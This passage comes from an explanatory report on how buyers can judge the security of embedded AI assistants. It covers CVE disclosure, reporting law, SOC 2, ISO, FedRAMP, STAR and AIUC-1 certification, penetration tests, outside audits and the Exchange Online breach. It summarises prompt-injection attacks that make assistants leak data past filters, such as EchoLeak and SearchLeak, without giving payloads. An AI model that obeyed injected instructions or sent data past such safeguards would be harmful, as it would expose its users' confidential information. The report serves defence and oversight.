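The word "critical" comes from Microsoft's separate scale of critical, important, moderate and low. For a hosted flaw, this label can matter more than the score, because Microsoft's 2024 commitment on CVEs depends on the label. SearchLeak received a CVE under that commitment despite its medium score.

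### Why CVE counts cannot rank vendors

In the 180 days before mid-November 2026, Microsoft issued 4,921 CVE records. GCVE lists 139 for Amazon over a period of the same length, so Microsoft's total is about 35 times as high. This ratio doesn't measure the relative security of their products, because Microsoft sells a much wider range of installed software, where nearly every repair needs a public notice. Microsoft also publishes critical cloud flaws that AWS's conditions might exclude.

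A vendor that searches harder for flaws and publishes more of them will look less secure. Suppose two vendors each have 100 flaws in an AI feature. The first finds and fixes 60 and publishes 30 of them, while the second finds and fixes 20 and publishes 2. The first vendor's record looks worse because it lists 15 times as many flaws, although the first has 40 flaws left and the second has 80.

Even one vendor's CVE total depends on how people count. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 219 CVEs, while the security firm CrowdStrike counted 206 for the same month. The CVE rules allow different totals for the same flaws. They recommend a separate CVE for each vulnerability that a vendor can fix independently, but a single one if the vendor is unsure. Microsoft could probably have justified either one CVE or three for the weaknesses in SearchLeak. If a fix is incomplete, a vendor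 may issue a new CVE or reuse the old one.

CVE counts have some uses. If an AI feature has been widely used for two years and has no CVEs, a customer should suspect that the vendor doesn't publish flaws in its hosted services and ask about its policy. A rise in one product's count can be informative if the vendor's policy and the amount of searching for flaws have stayed about the same, which was not true of Microsoft in 2026.

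Customers could compare vendors better by looking at the share of confirmed flaws each one published, how soon after the fix it published them, and whether its notices gave dates. They can check for the dates in public records but would have to ask the vendor for the other two.

### The case for saying nothing

The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that any public discussion of vulnerabilities can help attackers but argues that the benefits are greater. After a server-side fix, the main remaining danger is that attackers will look for variants of the flaw. This danger is a good reason to withhold the exact method until the vendor has searched for variants itself, but not to withhold the dates of exposure, which would not help anyone build an attack.

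A notice can also alarm people who can do nothing about it. Microsoft's 4,921 records in 180 days average 27 a day, more than a small company can investigate. If every minor cloud repair produced another record, customers might miss the few that matter. Vendors can reduce this problem with filters like Microsoft's, or by sending private notices only to exposed customers.

But customers may have work to do even after a complete repair. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft published eight critical advisories for hosted services on one day in May 2026, five of them with the maximum score of 10. One of the services was Power Pages, a website builder. Attackers had exploited an earlier flaw in Power Pages, which Microsoft disclosed in February 2025. Microsoft had already repaired the service, but it told affected customers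 how to check their sites for signs of an attack. After a Copilot flaw, a company might similarly need to check its logs, change passwords that appeared in exposed emails or warn its clients.

Silence can also affect researchers and other vendors. TechTarget reported that some researchers were so frustrated with how vendors handled cloud flaws that they had considered selling their findings to third parties. Google's security chief argued in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that AI companies should share research on flaws in their technology (Venables, 2024). Sharing is especially valuable for embedded AI features because their designs are similar. Any vendor whose assistant displays images could have learned from EchoLeak to check which approved sites forward requests.

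Vendors therefore have the strongest reason to withhold minor flaws and technical details, and the weakest reason to withhold a serious flaw that could have exposed customers' data. For such a flaw, a vendor could publish the dates, the affected features and how it searched for attacks without publishing the method of attack.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The laws below mostly require reports about harm or known attacks, which leaves vendors free to decide what to publish about other flaws.

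| Law | What triggers a report | Main deadlines | A fixed flaw with no known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reliable evidence of an attack using the flaw, or a severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Outside the reporting duty |
| NIS2 (EU) | A significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Outside |
| GDPR (EU) | A breach involving personal data | 72 hours for the customer to tell the regulator | Outside, unless data was exposed in another way |
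| US state laws | Unauthorised acquisition of, or in some states access to, listed kinds of personal data | Vary by state | Generally outside |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Generally outside |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases | Outside |

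The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026, including to products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It must provide more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. According to the Act's introductory text, flaws found through good-faith research don't trigger these reports, so a case like EchoLeak, with no known victims, would not have to be reported.

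A service that customers use entirely through a browser is generally not a product under the Act. The Act does cover remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. Copilot's servers would seem to qualify when they support a function of the installed Outlook app. The same flaw could therefore be covered in the installed version of a product but not in the browser version.

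From December 11, 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, even if no one exploited them, including a description, the impact and the severity. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring public advisories. It has limits for embedded AI features because the duty begins when a security update becomes available, a phrase that suits installed software better than a server-side fix, and because the required information doesn't include the period of exposure.

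NIS2 is an EU directive that requires organisations in important sectors, including cloud providers, to report significant incidents. Each member state applies it through national law. The final report is normally due a month after the 72-hour notification. For cloud providers, a separate EU regulation defines "significant" to include any case in which a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data related to the service. One confirmed data theft through an AI assistant could therefore require a report. Organisations don't have to report a flaw that hasn't led to an incident, though they can report near misses voluntarily.

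Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the company using an AI feature is usually the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the vendor is its processor. A processor that learns of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only for high-risk breaches. Lawmakers may since have adopted the change.

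Under the GDPR, a vulnerability becomes a breach only when it leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. This can happen without an attacker. If an assistant showed one customer's records to another by mistake, the vendor would have to report the breach to the customers concerned, even after fixing the cause.

The United States has no general federal breach notification law for private companies. Every state has its own, and most apply only to certain kinds of data, such as a name combined with a social security number or bank details. A vendor that holds such data for another company normally has to notify that company, which then notifies the people affected. Since January 2026, California has given companies 30 days to notify those people, with some exceptions. Many confidential emails contain none of the listed data, so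 their theft might not require notice. Public companies must also tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, but an unexploited flaw is not normally an incident under those rules.

The AI Act adds little for now. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. An assistant that summarises emails or support tickets would usually not be high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that duty does not extend to a help-desk vendor that only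 uses such a model.

Most of these duties depend on someone discovering an attack or breach, so a vendor that keeps records of outgoing requests for longer is more likely to find an old theft and have to report it. The EU regulation that defines significant incidents for cloud providers partly addresses this problem by requiring them to keep logs, which should cover relevant outbound network traffic where appropriate. A customer of such a provider can ask whether those logs cover the AI feature's requests, and whether the provider searched them before writing "Exploited: No". A customer that also wants to hear about serious flaws that nobody is known to have exploited will usually need a clause in its contract.

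## What certificates, test reports and questionnaires cover

Before signing a contract, a buyer usually gets several documents from the vendor, such as a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate, a penetration test summary and a completed questionnaire. Most of these concern the vendor's whole company or product. To learn anything from them about an embedded AI feature, the buyer has to find out whether the examiner included it, whether anyone attacked it or only described it, and how much it has changed since.

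### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's signed opinion on whether a vendor's stated controls existed or worked. Controls are the procedures and technical measures that protect customers' data. This kind of opinion is called an attestation, and Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that it is not a certification. A vendor that advertises itself as "SOC 2 certified" may have a report full of failed tests, so the buyer needs to read the report itself.

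The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, publishes the SOC 2 criteria, which are general aims such as restricting access to data. Each vendor designs its own controls to meet them, according to *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* by Bright Defense, which sells compliance services. Every report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Two vendors with equally clean reports may therefore have promised different things. One might require a second engineer to approve every change to the assistant's system prompt, while the other has no control that mentions AI.

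The current criteria date from 2017, and none is specifically about AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA published a draft in October 2026 with new "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, model monitoring and AI governance. If the AICPA approves it, the new version will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, though auditors may adopt it earlier. But Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a vendor's controls don't have to address every existing point of focus. Unless that changes, a clean report under the new criteria won't prove that the vendor has a control against prompt injection.

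In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests, by sampling, whether they worked over a period, often a year. Suppose engineers must get approval for every change but skip it 5% of the time. An auditor who checks 25 random changes has a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of finding no violation.

Sampling also shows only whether the vendor followed its procedure. If the control is a filter that scans emails for injections, the auditor might check twelve monthly records and confirm that the filter was always on. An attacker who adapts to the filter might still get past it most of the time.

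The vendor's management writes the system description, which sets the boundary of the examination. A buyer can search the description for the AI feature's product name, then look up the tests of any controls that apply to the feature. In those tests, "inquired" means that the auditor asked someone, and "inspected" means that the auditor looked at evidence. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that rushed reports may rely too heavily on inquiry.

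Many vendors of office and help-desk software buy their language model from another company. A vendor can leave that company out of its SOC report by using the carve-out method. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that this method excludes an outside supplier's services from both the system description and the examination. The auditor may confirm that the vendor reviews its model provider once a year, but doesn't examine who at the provider can read customers' prompts. Carve-outs are reasonable, since otherwise hundreds of auditors would examine the same cloud company. But the buyer then needs the model provider's own report, covering an overlapping period and the particular service the vendor uses.

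Some reports are also poor work. Companies that sell compliance software promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours and refer clients to accounting firms, some of which sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from such a firm could differ only in the client's logo. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that examinations with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients do not meet professional standards. The AICPA planned closer checks from June 2026, in which reviewers suspicious of a firm would compare several of its reports. A buyer with reports on several vendors from the same auditor can make the same comparison.

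### A feature that launched in October

Suppose a vendor's Type II report covers January to December. The vendor launched its AI assistant on October 1, and a buyer reads the report on June 15 of the following year. By then the assistant has been live for 257 days, and the report covers the first 92.

Suppose also that engineers made 600 changes to the product during the year, 20 of them to the assistant, and that the auditor sampled 25 of the 600. Even if the assistant was in scope, there is about a 42% chance that the sample included none of its changes. And if the vendor's annual penetration test was in May, the testers could not have attacked the assistant.

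| What the buyer wants to know | What the report supports |
|---|---|
| Did the vendor remove former employees' access last year? | Good evidence, if the auditor sampled this control and found no exceptions |
| Did engineers review changes to the assistant? | Some evidence, if the system description includes the assistant and the sample reached it |
| Can an outsider's email make the assistant leak data? | Almost nothing |
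| Does the model provider protect the prompts it receives? | Nothing directly, if the vendor carved the provider out |
| Is the assistant the same in June as it was in December? | Nothing |

Vendors often cover the months after the period a report covers with a bridge letter, in which management states that its controls haven't changed significantly. The auditor doesn't check this letter. It could be true even if the vendor had switched models and connected the assistant to staff mailboxes, because both changes could have gone through the same, unchanged approval procedure. A buyer would learn more from a dated list of changes made to the assistant in those months.

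### ISO certificates and FedRAMP

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body audits how a company identifies risks, chooses controls and corrects problems, then issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The certificate names the activities and sites it covers, so a certificate for "hosting and support" may not cover the team that builds the AI feature. The buyer also needs the statement of applicability, a separate document that lists which of the standard's 93 reference controls the company uses and explains why it left any out.

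ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. An auditor might check that the vendor has assessed an assistant's possible effects on people, assigned responsibility for it and made plans to monitor it. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard covers the management system rather than an agent's behaviour. A vendor can meet either ISO standard without anyone attacking its assistant during the audit.

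FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. Under its established process, vendors scan for known flaws every month, and services at the moderate and high levels need a penetration test every year. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance tells testers to try to cross from one customer's part of a service to another's, which public bug bounty rules often forbid. Under 20x, a newer route to approval, vendors supply more of the evidence through automated checks.

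A FedRAMP authorisation covers everything inside a defined boundary, but an AI feature may lie outside it. A vendor may also run a separate government edition that gets new features later than the commercial one. A private buyer therefore has to check that the authorised service is the one it will use, and that the testers tested the assistant with hostile text as well as attacking the website around it.

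### Standards written for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for AI systems. Version 1.1, from July 2026, has 247 controls and a matching questionnaire of 320 questions, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). The matrix covers prompt injection, model theft and manipulation of training data, among other topics.

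Vendors can publish their results in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. At Level 1, the vendor answers the questionnaire itself and can have software check the answers for an additional badge. An automated check can find incomplete answers, but it can't determine whether a filter described in an answer works. Level 2 adds an outside assessment that builds on ISO 27001, ISO 42001 or SOC 2. The Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* explains that when Level 2 began in November 2025, it consisted of an ISO 42001 certificate, the completed questionnaire and an automated score. A buyer should therefore check when a vendor reached Level 2 and by which route.

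The AIUC-1 standard comes closer to testing what an attacker could do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, says that an auditor must review production code, settings and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

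The vendor chooses which agent to certify under AIUC-1, and the standard doesn't define "agent", so a certificate may cover a product's customer-service bot but not the assistant that reads staff email. AIUC-1 also leaves most general security to other standards. When the Cloud Security Alliance compared it with the AI Controls Matrix, 104 of the matrix's 247 controls had no counterpart in AIUC-1, and 97 of those covered matters such as physical security and staff devices, which AIUC-1 leaves to SOC 2 or ISO 27001. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*) that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

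AIUC also has conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. According to an article on the Cloud Security Alliance website, it also helps vendors fix gaps before testing them. Zack Korman, who found the gap in Copilot's audit log, has argued that this arrangement creates conflicts at every step. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified unsafe agents. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much insurance AIUC sells and how often customers detect an attack and claim for it.

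A large number of tests can also sound more impressive than it is. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI platforms had undergone more than 900 technical tests for its AIUC-1 certificate, covering hallucinations and content safety as well as prompt injection. Buyers would need to know how many of the tests were injections, how many of those injections succeeded, and whether the testers changed their attacks after each failure.

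| Evidence | Was the AI feature in scope? | Did anyone attack it? | How old is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | See the system description | Not in the examination itself, though the vendor's controls may include a penetration test | Often covers a year, and ages from the end of that period |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | See the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability | The audit doesn't require it | Up to a year since the last audit |
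| STAR for AI Level 1 | See the questionnaire | No | As old as the vendor's answers |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | See the registry listing | Ask, since it may depend on the route | As old as the assessment behind it |
| AIUC-1 | See which agent the vendor chose | Yes | Up to three months for tests and a year for the audit |
| FedRAMP, moderate or high | See the authorisation boundary | Testers attack the service every year, but perhaps not with prompt injection | Up to a year for the penetration test |

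A vendor can change its model or system prompt in an afternoon, so even a three-month-old test may describe a different assistant.

### Penetration-test summaries

In a penetration test, a vendor hires people to attack its product for a fixed number of days. The full report could help criminals if any flaw remains unfixed, so buyers usually get a summary of a page or two. A summary that reports no critical findings means little unless it also describes what the testers did.

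Testers might spend nine days of a ten-day test on the website and one on the assistant. In LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's public challenge, successful teams made an average of 506 submissions before getting past the strongest single defence. A tester working by hand, at three minutes per submission, would need about 25 hours to make that many. Automated tools are much faster, so the summary should state whether the testers used any.

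A clean result is also more convincing if the testers could read the system prompt, the list of tools and the logs.

Some standard exclusions can leave the main threat to an AI feature untested. Many tests exclude "social engineering", which normally means tricking employees, but a tester might take it to rule out sending a deceptive email to the assistant. Excluding "third-party services" could rule out the model provider and any connected mailbox. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through Microsoft Teams, so testers whose contract covered only Copilot might have stopped before finding that route.

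"Remediated" can mean that the testers repeated the attack and it failed, or only that an engineer closed the ticket. For a prompt injection, the summary should also give the number of repeat attempts.

### Questions that draw checkable answers

Almost any vendor can truthfully answer yes to "Do you protect against prompt injection?" Buyers learn more from questions whose answers they can check against a document, a date or a test of their own.

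| Vague question | Question with a checkable answer |
|---|---|
| Are you SOC 2 compliant? | On which page does your latest report name this feature, and which tested controls apply to it? |
| Do you protect against prompt injection? | Which outgoing requests does ordinary code block whatever the model generates, and how can we test this? |
| Do you carry out regular penetration tests? | When did an outside firm last attack this feature, for how many days, and what was excluded? |
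| Do you fix flaws promptly? | For the last five serious flaws in this feature, when did you receive the report, deploy the fix and tell customers? |
| Do you vet your suppliers? | Which company runs the model, and what service and period does its latest audit report cover? |
| Do you log AI activity? | Can you send the log of a test request that reads a file and contacts an outside address, and how long do you keep such records? |
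| Do you test changes before release? | On which dates in the past six months did you change the model, system prompt or tools, and what attacks did you run after each change? |

A vendor may have good reasons to withhold some of these details. For example, a full list of filters and blocked addresses would help an attacker, so the vendor might share it only under a confidentiality agreement. Withholding the dates of a penetration test is harder to justify.

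Long questionnaires also take time that a vendor's security staff could spend on security. If a vendor has already published its responses to the Cloud Security Alliance's 320 questions, the buyer can read the answers first and send only a short list of questions about the feature.

### What certificates do well, and whether they predict breaches

Certificates and audit reports are useful for checking basic controls. For example, an auditor can check fairly reliably whether a vendor closes former employees' accounts, which an attacker could use to get in without prompt injection. Audits also make named people accountable, since a manager has to sign a description of the controls and an outsider records the exceptions. A common format lets a buyer compare ten vendors without auditing each one, which small companies couldn't afford to do.

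The evidence that certification prevents breaches is thin and mixed. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compared US hospitals that had attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and later fell. These hospitals vouched for their own compliance, so the results may not apply to outside audits.

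Weak certification can attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2011) found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had more to gain from the seal, and its issuer did little checking. A competing programme with stricter rules did better, which supports the AICPA's concern about quick SOC 2 reports.

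Breach rates for certified and uncertified software vendors would be hard to compare. Certified vendors tend to be larger, hold more valuable data and detect more attacks, so they could report more breaches even if certification made them safer. On the other hand, companies that already take security seriously may be more likely to seek a certificate.

Even a careful audit is a poor way to find unknown flaws, because the auditor checks controls that someone has already thought of. Before SearchLeak, for example, an auditor could have confirmed that Copilot's safety filter existed without noticing that it ran too late.

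In November 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first organisations to reach STAR for AI Level 2. By August 2026, Cato had reported the three ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

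## What an outside audit could establish

A certification audit mostly checks a vendor's general controls. After a flaw like SearchLeak, customers have narrower questions, such as whether the vendor fixed the cause and how it knows that nobody stole their data. An outside examiner could answer some of these, but how many depends on what the vendor lets the examiner see.

### What each level of access adds

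Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits require more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send a system inputs and study its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor study and modify the model's internal workings, and grey-box access reveals some of them. They use "outside-the-box access" to mean information about how a company built and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

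Outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access when Casper and colleagues wrote about them. The researchers argue that this makes unusual failures hard to find and prevents auditors from studying a system's filters separately from its model.

| | Injections that get past the filter | Share of those that the model obeys | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 5% | 60% | 3% |
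| Product B | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The products look equally safe from outside. But if attackers found a disguise that beat both filters without making the models less likely to follow the attackers' instructions, they would succeed 60% of the time against product A and 5% against product B. An auditor who could switch the filters off would see the difference in advance.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box testing, because it gives concrete evidence of how the real system behaves. This applies to embedded AI features too. Microsoft's documentation ruled out network traffic from Copilot's sandbox, but Cato's researchers found otherwise by testing the live product. Auditors with deeper access should therefore still test the live system.

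For most embedded AI features, an auditor would learn more from the vendor's source code than from the model's internals. A help-desk vendor that buys its model from another company may have no access to those internals, and ordinary code was at fault in much of the ServiceNow, SearchLeak and CoSnitch attacks. The table shows what an auditor could establish about such a feature. Each column includes the access in the columns to its left.

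| Question | Live product only | Logs and documents as well | Source code, prompts, filters and past flaw reports as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reported attack still work? | Yes, by repeating it | Also which safeguard stopped it, if the logs record this | Also whether a small change would revive it |
| Can data leave by another route? | Only for routes the examiner thinks of trying | Also for routes the documents mention | For every outgoing request in the code |
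| Did anyone use the flaw? | No | As far back as the records go | Also which traces an attack would have left |
| Does the audit log list every file the assistant reads? | Only for files whose contents appear in an answer | For any sampled request, by comparison with the vendor's internal records | Also why entries are missing |
| How many flaws remain? | Only from the examiner's own findings | Little more | A rough estimate from duplicate reports |

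### AVERI's proposal

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. The nonprofit argues that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", in the words of Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Conducting audits is not AVERI's main aim, but Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

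AVERI's main proposal is to audit companies whose models are at most a year behind the best available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels. An auditor at a higher level sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, with limited internal information | Differences between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
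| 2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews, and the ability to remove safeguards | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

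By January 2026, a few early audits had reached level 1, but levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from more auditing.

Two of the proposal's warnings apply to help-desk assistants, though it isn't designed for them. An auditor may examine a company's safest product and miss a riskier one. A good result for consumer Copilot, for example, would be weak evidence about the security of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The auditor may also test a version different from the one customers use, perhaps with a stricter filter or fewer tools. At level 2, auditors check that the two versions match.

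After a flaw is disclosed, an audit could apply much of level 2 to a small part of one product. The auditor would need to remove safeguards, read some internal records and interview the engineers who fixed the flaw, but would not need to examine the whole company.

### Five things an audit could deliver after an incident

Each of these would answer a question that customers can't fully answer themselves.

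| Result | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor could safely publish |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that the vendor fixed the cause | Code from before and after the repair, and a test copy with removable filters | The steps that ordinary code now blocks, the dates and the number of repeat attempts |
| A search for variants | Source code, a full list of tools and outgoing connections, and past flaw reports | How broadly the auditor defined the cause, how many places they checked, and how many variants the vendor repaired |
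| A test of log completeness | Internal records of what the assistant read | The share of missing entries for each kind of request, and the dates of any gap |
| A review of how the vendor ruled out exploitation | The vendor's searches and its records of outgoing requests | The records searched, the period they covered, and the share of planted thefts the search found |
| Duplicate-report rates | Every past report, with its finder and date | The number of reports, how many flaws had one or two reports, and the matching rule |

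An auditor could confirm the SearchLeak fix by testing each of the three weaknesses separately. One test would feed the page a finished answer containing a forbidden image address, to see whether the page blocks the image even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions. The auditor should also check that the repair hasn't broken something else, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend in their advice on red teams. If the vendor had repaired only one weakness, publishing that fact immediately could help attackers reuse the other two, so the auditor could give the vendor a deadline and publish afterwards.

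The auditor could search for variants by listing every function that makes an outgoing request and tracing whether text from the model can reach it, including in features that nobody has thought to attack. A customer can't compile such a list from outside.

An auditor with internal records could also detect files that an assistant read but left out of its answer, which the customer's own log test can't do. The auditor could compare the customer's log with records from the storage service that supplied the files. This comparison might have shown how many entries were missing because of the Copilot flaw that Zack Korman reported, and when the problem began.

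When a vendor says it found no exploitation, the auditor could test the vendor's search. The researchers who reported the flaw have usually carried out the attack on their own test accounts, on known dates. A search that misses those attacks would probably miss a criminal's too. The auditor could also plant 20 new thefts in test accounts without telling the search team. If the team found 16, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. The auditor would have to check separately whether old records still exist, because planted thefts only test whether the search recognises an attack.

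With duplicate-report rates, an auditor could estimate how many flaws remain, as described earlier. An auditor who works for several vendors might also notice when two of them have the same flaw, but would need permission from both to tell them.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

The nearest precedent for such an audit concerns an email breach that did not involve AI. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They reached mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

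The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The review explains that when someone signs in, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and they used it to sign their own tokens. Exchange Online should have rejected these tokens for business accounts, but a flaw in the code that checked them let them through. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

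Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for active keys that were too old.

#### What the logs showed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It noticed unusual activity on June 15, 2023, and contacted Microsoft the next day. It could see the activity because it had bought a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. Its security staff had also written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect programs opening mailboxes in unusual ways.

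Few if any other victims had the premium licence. Microsoft turned on detailed logging for the victims it identified, but it could not give them earlier records because it had never collected any. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken its data on June 21. Later logs showed that the hackers had had access since June 6. The department asked for Microsoft's internal logs but received only part of what it needed.

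The UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims also lacked detailed logs. Acting on Microsoft's first theory, which turned out to be wrong, the centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices to look for stolen tokens.

Investigators established that the premium log was reliable for this attack. CISA reproduced the hackers' method of extracting email, using valid tokens because it didn't have the stolen key, and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed records. This outside test of the log's completeness meant that customers who had the log could search it with some confidence.

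#### What the board learned

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published what it called the results of its investigation. It said the key had ended up in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved after a failure, and that the hackers had probably taken it from there. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board this in November but didn't correct the public account until March 12, 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

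Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because a customer who believes the vendor has found the cause will assume it has also fixed the flaw. The board had to ask several times before Microsoft published the correction. Without an outside body asking questions, customers might have relied on the wrong explanation for much longer.

The board also interviewed Microsoft's competitors and found that they used protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, recorded many of the tokens it issued, so it could recognise a forged one. A customer reading only Microsoft's own account could not have made that comparison. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

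The board never learned how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 theories without confirming any, partly because it lacked the necessary logs. The board worked mainly from interviews and written answers, and it had no power to demand evidence. Access to the source code would probably not have helped, because an examiner can't recover records that a vendor didn't keep.

The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by the providers themselves, at no extra charge and keep the records for at least six months. It also recommended that they issue CVEs for all cloud vulnerabilities, even when customers don't have to act. Microsoft's 2024 policy covers only critical flaws. Another recommendation would have created something like a regular audit, in which CISA would check major providers' security practices every year, publish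 the results and name any company that refused to answer.

#### What became of the board

On January 20, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, to end what it called the "misuse of resources" (The Record, *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against US telephone companies. A former member told Axios that any new members would probably have to start the review again (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025).

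The board was still empty in late November 2026, after a series of outages (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). One outage disrupted Microsoft's email service for most of a day, and Microsoft wrote the report on it. Rosenzweig (2026) argues in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that such explanations may be accurate, but that people have reason to doubt them when they come only from the company responsible.

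Members of Congress have proposed replacements. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with the power to demand evidence. On November 17, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. Hanson notes that both proposals will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 3, 2027.

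Even a restored board would leave most flaws in embedded AI features unexamined. The old board reviewed only significant incidents that senior officials assigned to it, and it completed three reviews in about three years. EchoLeak had no known victims, so it probably would not have qualified.

### Objections to outside audits

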